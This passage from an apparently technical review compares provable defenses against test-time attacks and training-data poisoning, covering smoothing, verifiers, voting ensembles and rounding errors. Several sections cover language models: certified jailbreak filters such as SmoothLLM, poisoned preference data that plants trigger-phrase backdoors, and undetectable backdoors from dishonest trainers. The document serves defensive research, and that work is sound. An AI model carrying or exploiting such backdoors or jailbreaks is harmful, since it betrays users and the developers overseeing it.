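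With one million copies per prompt, the GPT-4o filter had an average certified radius of 2.00 substitutions on 50 AdvBench prompts, or 2.02 when random tokens replaced the blanks. Such a filter would be expensive to run, because a prompt at the threshold produces only about one harmful-looking copy in every 22,000. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts but didn't measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set.

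A much larger radius may not be desirable for short prompts. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that replacing about three tokens could remove the harmful meaning from a typical AdvBench request, and a good filter should then change its answer. Certificates for longer prompts have more room to improve. When they repeated each request five times, the estimated limit on the radius rose to 14.6 substitutions, but the certified radius for a Llama-3-8B filter reached only 6.8.

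### Guarantees that depend on the attack

SmoothLLM, another defense against jailbreaks, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are harmful. Its original guarantee, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states formally, assumes that the attacker's suffix stops working once at least k of its characters change. Each altered copy then has some probability a of producing a harmless answer, and the defense succeeds when at least half the copies do. With ten copies and a = 0.8, that happens 99.4% of the time.

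The assumption limits both the size of the attack and how it behaves. An attacker who finds a sturdier suffix might lower a to 0.4, and the defense would then succeed only 37% of the time. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the success of two known attacks declines gradually as more characters change, instead of dropping to zero. It replaces the assumption with a probability of failure estimated from such attacks. This is more realistic, but the guarantee still doesn't cover a new attack that behaves differently. Chen and colleagues also calculated a certificate for SmoothLLM without such an assumption. For the GPT-4o filter, it covered an average of 3.84 changed characters.

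Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, randomly remove tokens from the user's part of the prompt and claim a certificate for a limited number of changed tokens. On Llama-3, their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The 1.2% figure was measured on the attacks they ran and is not a certified upper limit on the success rate of other attacks.

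### Voting on each generated token

A poisoning certificate for a chatbot has to cover a whole answer, and changing one token can affect every token after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend Deep Partition Aggregation to this problem. They split the fine-tuning data into separate shards and fine-tune a copy of the same pretrained model on each. The attacker can insert or delete up to k training examples with any content.

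The models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, and vote on the next one. If k changes cannot alter the first vote, every model still continues from the same text, so the usual voting proof also applies to the second token. The certificate for an answer is therefore the smallest certificate among its tokens.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that the attacker can't change the answer at all, while validity means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful answer, although harmless changes in wording are allowed. Suppose 14 of 20 models vote to begin with "Sorry", five with "I" and one with "Sure". The first token is stable against four changed votes, because putting "I" ahead of "Sorry" takes five. Putting "Sure" ahead takes seven, so the attacker can't force that opening with six.

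### Certified results and their cost

For the stability tests, Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains pairs of preferred and rejected answers, into 20 shards. The table shows their results with the run-off voting method:

| Model | First token stable: 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes | Average stable opening: 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
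| OLMo-1B | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 8.1 tokens | 3.7 tokens | 0.8 tokens |
| Gemma2-2B | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% | 8.3 tokens | 3.2 tokens | 0.8 tokens |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% | 8.0 tokens | 4.5 tokens | 1.3 tokens |

Even one changed training example limits the guarantee to about the first eight tokens, which is less than most sentences.

The validity results look stronger. With nine changes, the reported guarantee is that the attacker can't force the first eight or nine tokens of a chosen harmful answer, on average. Considering 100 prompts together raises the average to over 21 tokens, because one set of poisoned examples can't affect every prompt equally. The larger figure is not a guarantee for any particular prompt.

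The printed formulas for validity appear to contain errors. If 11 of 20 models vote for a safe token and nine for the harmful one, two changed votes are enough for the harmful token to win. The printed formula gives at least nine changes, because it includes the votes the harmful token already has. The calculation for groups of prompts lets the attacker change only models that already choose the harmful token, which contradicts its proof. These may be misprints that don't affect the software, but either error would make the certificates too large if the software contains it.

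The largest experiment fine-tuned 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B, each on 100 examples, to choose among 150 software tools. The median certificate was 249 changed examples, or 0.5% of the 50,000 in the dataset. This is almost the maximum possible with 500 votes, so the models must have agreed nearly unanimously on the typical request. They chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

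Running all 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove most of the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, because the models could share the earlier layers' computation, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163. Voting on several tokens at once also reduces the computation needed to check for harmful phrases, but models that word the same answer differently then split the vote.

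Ghitu and Wicker also tested the defense against an actual backdoor, poisoning about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. Against the strongest attacks, voting among 20 models reduced the success rate from 40–48% to under 6%. No certificate covers an attack this large, since it would put poison in essentially every shard. Each of the 20 models trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so shorter training may account for part of the improvement.

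### Pretraining data and frontier models

These poisoning certificates cover only fine-tuning data, while a language model learns mostly from a much larger pretraining dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor stayed nearly constant across models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

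A certificate stated as a percentage can therefore be misleading. An attack that needs a fixed number of documents makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset, so the certificate should be judged by whether it covers that number. A voting defense can certify against at most half as many changes as it has models, however much data each model has. The tool-choosing system's 0.5% is about 250 examples. In a dataset of a billion documents, 0.5% would be five million, and certifying against that many changes would take at least ten million models.

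Neither test-time nor training-time certificates cover the answers of a frontier model. The most capable model in the test-time experiments was GPT-4o, but its certificate applied only to a filter's verdict on short prompts with about two changed tokens. Chen and colleagues describe how smoothing could in principle certify a model's own answers, but they expect this to be difficult in practice and tested only filters. The largest model in the training-time experiments had about four billion parameters, and its certificate covered only the preference data used to fine-tune it.

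## How far apart the two kinds of defense are

Test-time certificates now cover ImageNet classifiers with billions of parameters, while training-time certificates for reasonably accurate models are mostly limited to CIFAR-10 or to fine-tuning data. The table gives one typical result for each method, with standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

| Attack | Method | Largest case | Example result | Cost of a certificate | Change to training |
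|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test time | Interval training | ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255: 53.7% / 35.8% | Two passes, or up to 1,000 seconds with a complete verifier | New loss function |
| Test time | Branch and bound | VGG-16, 138 million parameters | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255: 83.5% / 66.0% | Up to 1,000 seconds, sometimes without an answer | None, but certified training helps greatly |
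| Test time | Lipschitz networks | ImageNet, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255: 57.0% / 41.2% | One pass | New architecture, trained from scratch |
| Test time | Randomized smoothing | ImageNet, pretrained classifier | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.5: 82.8% / 71.1% | 10,000 to 100,000 passes | None with a good denoiser |
| Training time | Outlier removal | Linear classifier, 25,000 reviews | MNIST-1-7, 30% poison, true class centres: 99% / about 93% | One optimization for the whole test set | Filter and linear model |
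| Training time | Voting | 1.28 million images at 64 × 64 pixels | CIFAR-10, ten insertions or deletions: 70.2% / 46.4% | One pass through each of 50 models | A separate model for each part of the data |
| Training time | Noise and privacy | CIFAR-10 | MNIST-1-7, 4% of labels changed: 94.5% / 75% | A formula for linear models, otherwise 500 to 10,000 trained models | Noise, often with subsampling |
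| Training time | Bounds on the training run | 2 million records, 50 hidden neurons | Two Moons, every coordinate moved by 0.01: 81.4% certified | From under two extra training runs to many hours | Fixed seed and data order, sometimes clipped gradients |
| Test time | Language-model filters | GPT-4o | 20-token suffix, Llama 2: flags 92% of harmful prompts and 3% of safe ones | 21 to one million filter runs | None |
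| Training time | Language-model voting | 20 copies of a 4-billion-parameter model | Tool choice: 67% accurate, median certificate of 249 examples | One pass through each of 500 models | A separate fine-tuned copy for each shard |

Test-time defenses can handle larger problems, but voting defenses against training-time attacks can be faster per prediction because they do most of their computation before deployment. Wang and Feizi's 16 models took about 2.4 milliseconds to classify each reduced ImageNet image, and the same votes determine both the label and the certificate. Cohen's smoothing algorithm took 110 seconds to certify one full-size image.

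Researchers are reducing the computation that both kinds of defense require. BagFlip, which combines subsampling with random pixel changes, requires a preparatory calculation in which the number of operations grows with d³ + k²d², where d is the number of pixels and k is the size of each bag. Rose and Oprea derived a formula for which it grows only with k²s², where s is the number of pixels the attacker can change in each image. With 784 pixels, bags of 50 and s = 2, this reduces the calculation from about two billion operations to about 10,000, ignoring constant factors, but the defender still has to train all the models.

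*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reduces computation at test time by weakening the guarantee. It uses a sound certificate to calibrate a test that needs less computation, then relies on that test after deployment. The calibration limits the rate of false approvals on average, not for each input, so it offers little protection when the attacker chooses the input.

### Who calls the field mature

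The clearest statements about the gap come from one research group. Sosnin and colleagues call certification against training-data changes "relatively under-explored". In 2026, three of the four researchers co-wrote *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, which describes the test-time side as a "mature field". Both papers introduce training-time methods, so the group has a reason to present that area as neglected.

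*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) defines certified robustness as a proof against a threat model on the input, which excludes poisoned training data. Research on test-time defenses also has a standard file format and a yearly competition, in which every instance starts from a network whose weights are already fixed.

The dates of similar results give a rough measure of the delay. The first exact certificates for ordinary gradient training came nine years after Reluplex, in experiments with single-layer linear models. These are only signs of activity, since they don't count papers. A survey of test-time defenses would also naturally define its subject by the input.

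### Why one scale does not fit both

An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows about 10^3,780 versions of a CIFAR-10 test image. An attacker who can replace one training example with any image and any label can create about 10^7,400 training sets. The training-time attacker has far more options, but replacing one of 50,000 examples rarely changes a particular prediction, while a well-chosen change to the test image within the 8/255 limit usually changes an undefended network's prediction.

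A single training-time attack may cause the model to mislabel many inputs that nobody has altered, whereas a test-time attacker has to alter each input they want mislabeled.

Certified accuracy doesn't show how far apart the two kinds of defense are, because it depends on the attack size that researchers choose to report. On CIFAR-10, voting among 50 models certified 67.9% of images against one change to the training set, 46.4% against ten and 19.4% against 20. Interval training certified 35.8% against pixel changes of up to 8/255. That figure lies between the last two, but this doesn't make a pixel change of 8/255 equivalent to 15 poisoned images.

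A defense that covers both attacks at once allows a limited comparison. In the earlier example of 100 voting models with noise on the test image, allowing a trigger of size 0.25 meant the defense could tolerate nine fewer poisoned training examples. That number would change with a different noise level or vote share.

### The case that the gap is overstated

Voting's guarantee is deterministic, and it holds for base models of any type and poisoned examples with any content and any label. No test-time defense could offer such a guarantee against unlimited changes to the input, because an attacker could replace the ship photograph with one of a truck, and "truck" would then be the right answer.

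Large pretrained models may also make training-time certificates more practical. In few-shot learning, a developer adapts such a model without changing its weights, using only a handful of labelled examples per class. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) describes some existing certificates for this setting that work like a vote among either separate classifiers or an input's nearest neighbours. Training on so few examples takes little compute, so voting requires much less compute than usual.

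However, these certificates again leave out the pretraining data, and voting still loses much of its accuracy on large problems such as ImageNet.

### How solid the test-time lead is

Interval training has raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by less than four percentage points since 2018, and networks trained this way still misclassify almost half of the unaltered images.

Some of the reported progress may be due to chance. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that certified robustness differs between training seeds by a larger margin than most published improvements. Choosing the best seed may not help, because a seed with above-average robustness on one test set may not be above average on another.

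These proofs also cover a narrower range of attacks than a deployed system might face. De Palma notes that high certified accuracy at one ℓ∞ radius doesn't generally guarantee robustness even to the same change on images very different from the training data. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that take pictures and text, but only against changes to the picture. It covers several distance measures and geometric changes, but acknowledges that these can't include every strategy an attacker might use.

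Verifiers can handle some changes that are more realistic, but often only tiny ones. The 2026 competition included MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots in which the camera moves. Ladner and colleagues give examples of a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera moves much further than that in ordinary use.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

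Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position*, a talk at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They identify three problems: certificates detect without distinguishing, practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and users may expect too much from the word "guaranteed".

The first problem is that an attacked input can have a certificate too. Suppose a ship photograph is at distance 2 from a linear classifier's boundary, and an attacker moves it 3 straight across the boundary. The altered image is at distance 1 on the truck side, so a sound verifier gives it a certified radius of 1 for the label "truck". The certificate is true, since every image within that distance also gets the label "truck", but it doesn't indicate that the input was originally a ship.

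Distance is symmetric, which partly answers the objection. A certificate of radius 1 on the received image also covers any original within distance 1, so a defender who knows that no attacker can move an image further than that also knows that the original would have received the same label. The certificate is misleading only when the attack exceeds the radius, as it did here. In practice nobody enforces such a limit, so the objection still applies to anyone who takes a certificate as evidence that an input is clean.

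The same reasoning applies to poisoned data. A vote certified for 45 changes gives no warning if the attacker made 60. But a limit on the number of changes may be easier to justify if the defender controls where the data come from.

*MRCert* (2026) addresses the problem for patch attacks, in which an attacker can replace a small area of the image with anything. It measures certification separately for clean images and for images that already contain a patch. On patched ImageNet images, it did better than a rival voting method by 8.2% for 16-pixel patches and 3.5% for 32-pixel patches. On clean images, it did 6.9% better for the smaller patches and 1.7% worse for the larger ones. These figures are theoretical lower bounds derived from clean images.

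The table shows Cullen's second problem, the lack of criteria. A developer choosing between an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 needs to know which one matches the changes that real attackers make, but neither number indicates this.

### Rounding errors

A certificate can also be false because computers round numbers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives the example of a network with two tiny weights of opposite sign, so its answer changes when the input passes zero. Because of rounding, the code of an earlier method computed a Lipschitz constant of 0, which would mean that no change to the input could alter the answer. The verified certifier instead returned a safe bound of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹².

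A certifier that computes exactly can still issue false certificates, because the network itself rounds. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions. For normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search around the certified test images found no false certificates at the usual radii.

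An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network, then cancelled it in the output layer. With exact arithmetic this would have almost no effect. But in the usual 32-bit format, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.3 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0.3125.

The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. These counts are minimums because the search may have missed others.

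To make the arithmetic sound, Murray's method adds a safety margin for rounding error. It calculates how far rounding could move the scores for any image within the radius, and issues a certificate only if the lead exceeds both this error and the largest change an attacker can cause. The method rejected every certificate known to be false and took only milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. The margin eliminated few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding before deployment restored most of those lost. Murray checked the mathematics with a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

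Other sound tools can lose far more. The 32-bit version of ERAN, an older verifier, lost most of its certificates on most of Murray's models because its allowance for rounding was so large. PyRAT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

Voting avoids some of this difficulty because votes are whole numbers. Its proof still requires deterministic training, which parallel hardware can prevent by adding numbers in a different order from run to run.

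### Use outside research

There is little evidence that either kind of defense is used in practice. The best-documented industrial interest in test-time verification comes from aviation. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-systems company, contributed a competition benchmark of networks that use a component's sensor readings to estimate how long it will last. One property requires the estimate to stay stable when 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Another requires the estimate to move in the right direction as the readings change.

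Collins Aerospace wants such methods because aviation authorities must approve new safety-critical functions. In 2023 it published a report with EASA, the European aviation regulator, on using formal methods for this purpose. But the benchmark describes future avionics, so it is evidence that the company is preparing to use these methods, not that a certified network is already in service.

Verification speed matters less for a controller with only a few inputs than for an image classifier, because a verifier can check all the controller's possible inputs before deployment. An image classifier needs a new certificate for every image, and Brau and colleagues argue that complete verification is too slow for even loosely real-time use on networks of interesting size.

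The training-side methods closest to practical use serve other purposes. Sosnin and colleagues describe differential privacy as widely adopted, but developers use it to protect personal data. They also describe SISA, which trains models on separate shards of the data so that a developer can delete someone's data by retraining only the affected models. SISA has almost the same structure as a voting defense, so an organization that already uses it could calculate poisoning certificates from the models' votes with little extra work.

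## Why test-time certificates advanced faster

Seven explanations could explain the gap. The best supported is that a training run is much harder to bound than one pass through a trained network. The next best supported are that a network can be trained to suit a test-time bound, that it is hard to search over which examples an attacker changes, and that retraining takes a lot of computation. Limits on what any learner can recover from poisoned data are a better explanation for why training-time certificates are small than for why they came late. A later start explains little, and there is little evidence about the role of research attention and benchmarks. This ranking is inferred from the cases in the earlier sections because few experiments isolate one cause.

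### Bounding a whole training run

At test time the weights are fixed, so a linear layer multiplies each uncertain activation by a known number. Linear bounds such as CROWN's are exact for that layer and lose precision only at the ReLUs.

When the training data may be poisoned, the weights are uncertain as well as the activations, so a layer multiplies one unknown by another. Suppose a weight is between 1 and 2 and an activation is between 1 and 3. At the midpoints, 1.5 and 2, the true product is 3. The tightest straight-line bounds, which Sosnin and colleagues use to simplify such products, allow any value from 2.5 to 3.5. The largest error on either side is a quarter of the product of the two widths, here (1 × 2)/4 = 0.5. This error disappears if the weight is known exactly and quadruples if both ranges double. Weight ranges tend to widen with every training step, so the error compounds.

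An exact calculation avoids these errors, but it is far larger for a training run than for a single prediction. A mixed-integer program that verifies one prediction needs at most one yes-or-no variable per ReLU. A program that covers a training run needs one for every ReLU, for every example in the batch, at every step, plus one per training example to record whether the attacker changed it. For a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, trained for 500 steps on batches of 100, one prediction needs at most 100 variables, while the training run needs about five million. The training problem also has roughly 7.5 million constraints (ignoring constant factors) that multiply unknowns together, while the test-time problem has none.

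In effect, the training problem contains a copy of the test-time problem for every forward pass during training, and all the copies depend on each other. Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 30 epochs would create 1.5 million copies. The backward passes add further constraints, which Sosnin and colleagues say optimization researchers have studied much less than those from the forward pass.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from techniques that researchers have used against both test-time and training-time attacks. Interval bounds certify convolutional networks on reduced ImageNet at test time, but against poisoning they have been useful mainly for small networks or the last layers of larger ones. Exact solvers handle test-time problems with thousands of ReLUs when most of them stay either active or inactive. For poisoning, the experiments in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning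 Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* went no further than a single linear layer and a few hundred examples. The techniques in each pair are similar, so the main difference is what the researchers had to bound.

The half-moons experiment also supports the idea that errors compound, because most of the looseness there came from treating the training steps separately.

The difficulty of bounding training explains why certificates for a single, ordinarily trained model lag behind. Voting avoids this difficulty because it doesn't analyze what happens during training, and on MNIST it certified more than Abstract Gradient Training at every attack size tested. The difficulty therefore can't explain why voting loses so much accuracy on ImageNet.

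### Training a network to suit the bound

Test-time verifiers would also have achieved much less without certified training. In De Palma's experiments, the verifier could certify almost none of the predictions made by the adversarially trained teacher, but many of those made by the student, whose training loss included a bound. Gradient descent can make this improvement because the bound depends directly on the weights and takes little computation.

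A poisoning bound depends on the whole training run. The defender can't adjust the final weights directly, only the settings that produce them, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the limit on each gradient. To test a new setting, the defender has to compute the bound for another training run. Adding the bound to the training loss would also change the procedure the certificate has to cover, because poisoned data could influence the gradients of the extra term.

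Most training-time researchers therefore adjust these settings by hand. For example, Sosnin and colleagues found that raising the limit on each gradient could improve certified accuracy on retinal scans but made the model less accurate when it was not under attack.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) shows that a defender can minimize a training-time bound automatically in simple cases. In its threat model, examples arrive one at a time, and each is poisoned with a fixed probability. The attacker watches the model change and chooses each new poison accordingly.

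Their certificate uses a function λ that assigns a number to every possible set of model parameters. For any λ, the attacker's average gain over a long run is at most the highest possible value of:

(attacker's gain now) + (expected λ after the next update) − (λ now)

The maximum covers every parameter value and every allowed poison. Over a long run, the changes in λ average out to zero, so the average gain can't exceed this maximum. A well-chosen λ makes the bound tight.

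Suppose a program estimates the average of a stream of numbers. After each new number z, it updates its estimate θ as follows:

new θ = θ + η(z − θ − σθ)

Here η is the learning rate, and σ controls how strongly the program pulls the estimate towards zero. The clean numbers average 0, 5% of the stream is poison, and no poisoned number can exceed 10. The attacker wants θ to be as high as possible.

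Setting λ(θ) = θ/(η(1 + σ)) cancels all the terms containing θ. The bound on the average estimate is then (0.05 × 10)/(1 + σ), which is 0.5 for σ = 0 and 0.25 for σ = 1. This short calculation covers every strategy, including those that react to the model.

The protection also makes the program less accurate when there is no attack. If the clean numbers averaged 2 instead, an unattacked program with σ = 1 would settle around an estimate of 1. Bose and colleagues therefore choose the settings that minimize a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the certified bound, averaged over many simulated data distributions. They call this meta-learning because the settings that control learning are themselves learned.

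This calculation covers only estimating averages and linear classifiers, with regularization or added noise as the defense. The general formula applies to any learning algorithm, but evaluating it for a neural network is an unsolved problem. It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that training-time certificates for networks would improve substantially if defenders could optimize them as easily as test-time bounds.

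### Searching over which examples to change

Suppose an attacker may change five labels among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. There are about 2.6 × 10^21 ways to choose the five images. Each image can receive any of nine wrong labels, so there are 9^5 = 59,049 ways to relabel each set of five. The attacker therefore has about 1.5 × 10^26 possible attacks. Checking a billion poisoned training sets per second would take about five billion years.

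This number doesn't explain the gap, because a test-time attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 has even more options, around 10^3,780 possible images. Verifiers can handle this larger set because each pixel value varies independently within a range, which makes it easy to minimize a linear function over the whole set.

The choice of which labels to flip is discrete. A relaxation can make it continuous by allowing fractional flips, but it then covers attacks that are impossible in practice, such as half-flipping ten labels instead of fully flipping five.

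Even so, searching over discrete changes can be easy. For the infinitely wide networks with strong regularization, each training label adds a fixed amount to the prediction, so sorting those amounts finds the worst set of label flips. Voting also simplifies the search, because the certificate depends only on how many parts of the data the attacker can alter. The search becomes hard when the effect of changing one example depends on which others the attacker changes.

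The half-moons experiment indicates how much such choices can matter. Sosnin and colleagues bounded the whole training run in four ways, treating the yes-or-no variables and the products of unknowns either exactly or approximately:

| Yes-or-no variables | Products of unknowns | Total width of the parameter ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 15.3 |
| Exact | Straight-line bounds | 16.6 |
| Fractions allowed | Exact | 201.9 |
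| Fractions allowed | Straight-line bounds | 207.7 |

In the half-moons model, letting yes-or-no variables take fractional values made the ranges about 13 times wider, while approximating products hardly widened them. Approximating products should matter much more in a neural network, where uncertain weights multiply uncertain activations. The half-moons model had no such products because it was linear with known inputs. Its remaining products each involved a yes-or-no variable, and straight-line bounds are exact for those.

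The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's choice, because two kinds of yes-or-no variables were relaxed together. Some recorded which labels the attacker had flipped, and others recorded whether each example still had a positive loss at each step. The result shows only that discrete decisions were the main source of looseness in this one small problem.

The choice of examples also complicates randomized smoothing, because subsampling allows too many possible bags for Cohen's proof to be practical in most cases. Rose and Oprea point out that researchers using the older approach also had to derive a new certificate by hand whenever they changed the noise or the threat model.

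### The cost of a vote

In Cohen's smoothing algorithm, each vote takes one forward pass, which took about a millisecond on ImageNet. When the noise is in the training data, each vote requires training a new model. Hong and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to train each CIFAR-10 model, over 10,000 times as long, although the experiments used different datasets and hardware.

Reusing the models removes much of this difference. The noisy training sets don't depend on the test image, so the same models can vote on every image, whereas votes on noisy copies of one test image can't be reused for another. The training time for Hong's 10,000 models is about 15 seconds per image when spread over the 10,000 test images, and would be 0.15 seconds over a million. Each image would still need a pass through all 10,000 models, but that is a tenth of the 100,000 passes Cohen's algorithm uses.

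Reusing models across images creates a statistical problem, because one unlucky set could produce false certificates for many images at once. Jia and colleagues dealt with this by limiting the chance of any false certificate among the 10,000 test images to 0.1%, which allows each image a 0.00001% chance. The stricter limit has little effect on the certificates. If 1,000 models vote unanimously, the lower bound on the winner's true vote share falls from 0.993 to 0.984.

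Retraining is a bigger problem for large models. A developer with the budget for only one training run can't train a thousand models, let alone retrain them all for new data. This probably explains why noise-based poisoning certificates have mostly been limited to small images or fine-tuning.

On reduced ImageNet, training 16 narrower models on separate parts of the data took less time than training one ordinary model, but accuracy still fell sharply when the models voted, mostly because each had too little data. Training time therefore doesn't explain the limits of this kind of voting.

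### When poison outweighs the evidence

Some poisoning attacks defeat every learning algorithm. Suppose 20 training photographs show a rare traffic sign labelled "no entry", and nothing else in the data indicates what the sign means. An attacker adds 20 copies labelled "yield". The training set would be the same if "yield" were correct and the attacker had added the "no entry" copies. Because the data is identical in both cases, no algorithm can be right in both.

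The lethal dose conjecture extends this idea to ordinary images. If it is correct, voting's certificates are small partly because the problem is hard, rather than because of a lack of research.

Provable defenses against test-time attacks at the usual radii probably have more room for improvement than those against training-time attacks. A person can still recognize a ship after every pixel value has changed by up to 8/255, so the image contains the information needed to classify it. The best certified accuracy at that radius is only about 40%, which suggests that the methods are the main limitation.

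These limits better explain why training-time certificates are small than why they came late. Researchers could have found voting certificates years earlier, even if the achievable radius was always going to be small.

The limit also depends on the threat model. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), Wang and Feizi point out that a defender often has no reliable limit on the number of poisoned examples, because an attacker can keep posting material online or pose as many different users. Wang and Feizi instead limit how early the attack began or how long it lasted, and assume that the attacker can't falsify the dates on which the defender's system received the data.

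Their defense trains a new model in each period on recent data and takes a vote among the latest models. Suppose a company trains one model a month and uses the latest 11. Nine vote for one label and two for another. If an attack began within the last three months, it can affect only the three newest models. At worst the vote becomes six to five, so the prediction stays the same however many examples the attacker added. If each model uses two months of data, an attack that lasted two months affects at most three models, so the prediction also stays the same whenever the attack took place.

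### A dishonest trainer

Training-time certificates normally assume that the developer follows the stated training procedure. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection can detect.

A sound test-time certificate still holds for such a model because it depends only on the final weights, but it doesn't cover a trigger larger than the certified radius.

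A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan rely on patterns in the correct labels instead of properties of the model. A simple case illustrates the principle. Suppose each input is a list of zeros and ones, and the correct label is 1 if certain positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The defender wants the label for an input x, which may contain a trigger:

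1. Choose a random list r of zeros and ones.
2. Create a second list, s, by flipping the entries of x wherever r contains a one.
3. Ask the model to label r and s, and return 0 if the two labels match or 1 if they differ.
4. Repeat with new random lists and take the majority answer.

The correct label for x always follows this rule. The defender never gives x itself to the model, and r and s are each completely random, so the attacker can't control either one. If the model is wrong on 1% of all possible inputs, each pair gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time. The majority answer from many pairs is then almost certain to be correct for every x, including inputs with a trigger.

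The 2024 paper proves related results for labels that nearly follow a linear or polynomial function, and for a broader class of functions dominated by a few simple patterns. The defender needs only the model's answers, not its weights. But no rule of this kind is known for labeling photographs of ships and trucks, so the method isn't yet a general defense for image classifiers.

### A later start and borrowed methods

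Research on poisoning started at least as early as research on test-time attacks. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) traces a description of the threat to 2008, five years before researchers reported adversarial examples in deep networks. Steinhardt's certificate against poisoning appeared in the same year as Reluplex, although practical certificates for individual predictions followed only around 2020.

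Many of the later training-time methods adapted techniques from test-time research, which made some delay unavoidable:

| Technique | Early test-time use | Early use against poisoning | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing's worst-case proof | 2019 | 2020, for label flips and bagging | 1 year |
| Interval bounds | 2018 | 2024, for gradient training | 6 years |
| Smoothing with f-divergences | 2020 | 2026 | 6 years |
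| Exact search over network states | 2017 | 2026, for gradient training | 9 years |

The one-year delay for smoothing shows that researchers could transfer an idea quickly when it treated training as a black box. Interval bounds and exact search had to follow the training run, and both took much longer. This fits the explanation that training is hard to bound, but the f-divergence method is an exception, because it also treats training as a black box and did not transfer quickly. Four cases are too few to tell how much of the delay came from technical difficulty and how much from lack of interest.

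Ideas have also moved in the other direction, as when PixelDP adapted differential privacy to test images.

### Attention and shared benchmarks

The yearly verification competition may have sped up later work on verifiers, but it can't have caused the early advances, because interval training, CROWN and Gaussian smoothing all appeared before it began.

Demand from industry is also an unlikely cause, since practitioners appear to worry at least as much about poisoning. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organizations and asked which attack would affect them most. The answers included:

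| Attack | Organizations choosing it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Backdoored models | 4 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Adversarial examples in the physical world | 0 |

Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning stood out because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. They also note that the organizations had no physical products such as cars or drones, which may explain the lack of concern about physical attacks.

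The sample was small, and 22 of the 28 organizations worked in security-sensitive fields. The answers add up to 29, although each organization was supposed to choose only one. The question measured expected harm, not how likely an attack was.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found reports of both evasion and poisoning in practice. Participants were more concerned about ordinary security problems, such as access control and botnets. In written answers, 69 participants explained why poisoning was highly relevant to them, compared with 54 for evasion. But the poisoning question came first, so some participants may have stopped writing explanations by the time they reached the evasion question.

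Participants who knew more about attacks on machine learning also tended to rate individual attacks as more worrying. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through an online community for an adversarial-robustness toolkit, so their sample may overstate concern about both kinds of attack.

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* calls poisoning the most feared threat, but it relies on earlier work for this claim and may not provide independent evidence.

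None of these surveys measured how much attention researchers gave to each problem. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) counted papers whose titles and abstracts matched a search for poisoning attacks on machine learning. The yearly total rose from zero to 22 over nine years. The survey gives no equivalent count for evasion, so its figures show that interest in poisoning grew, but not whether poisoning received less attention than evasion.

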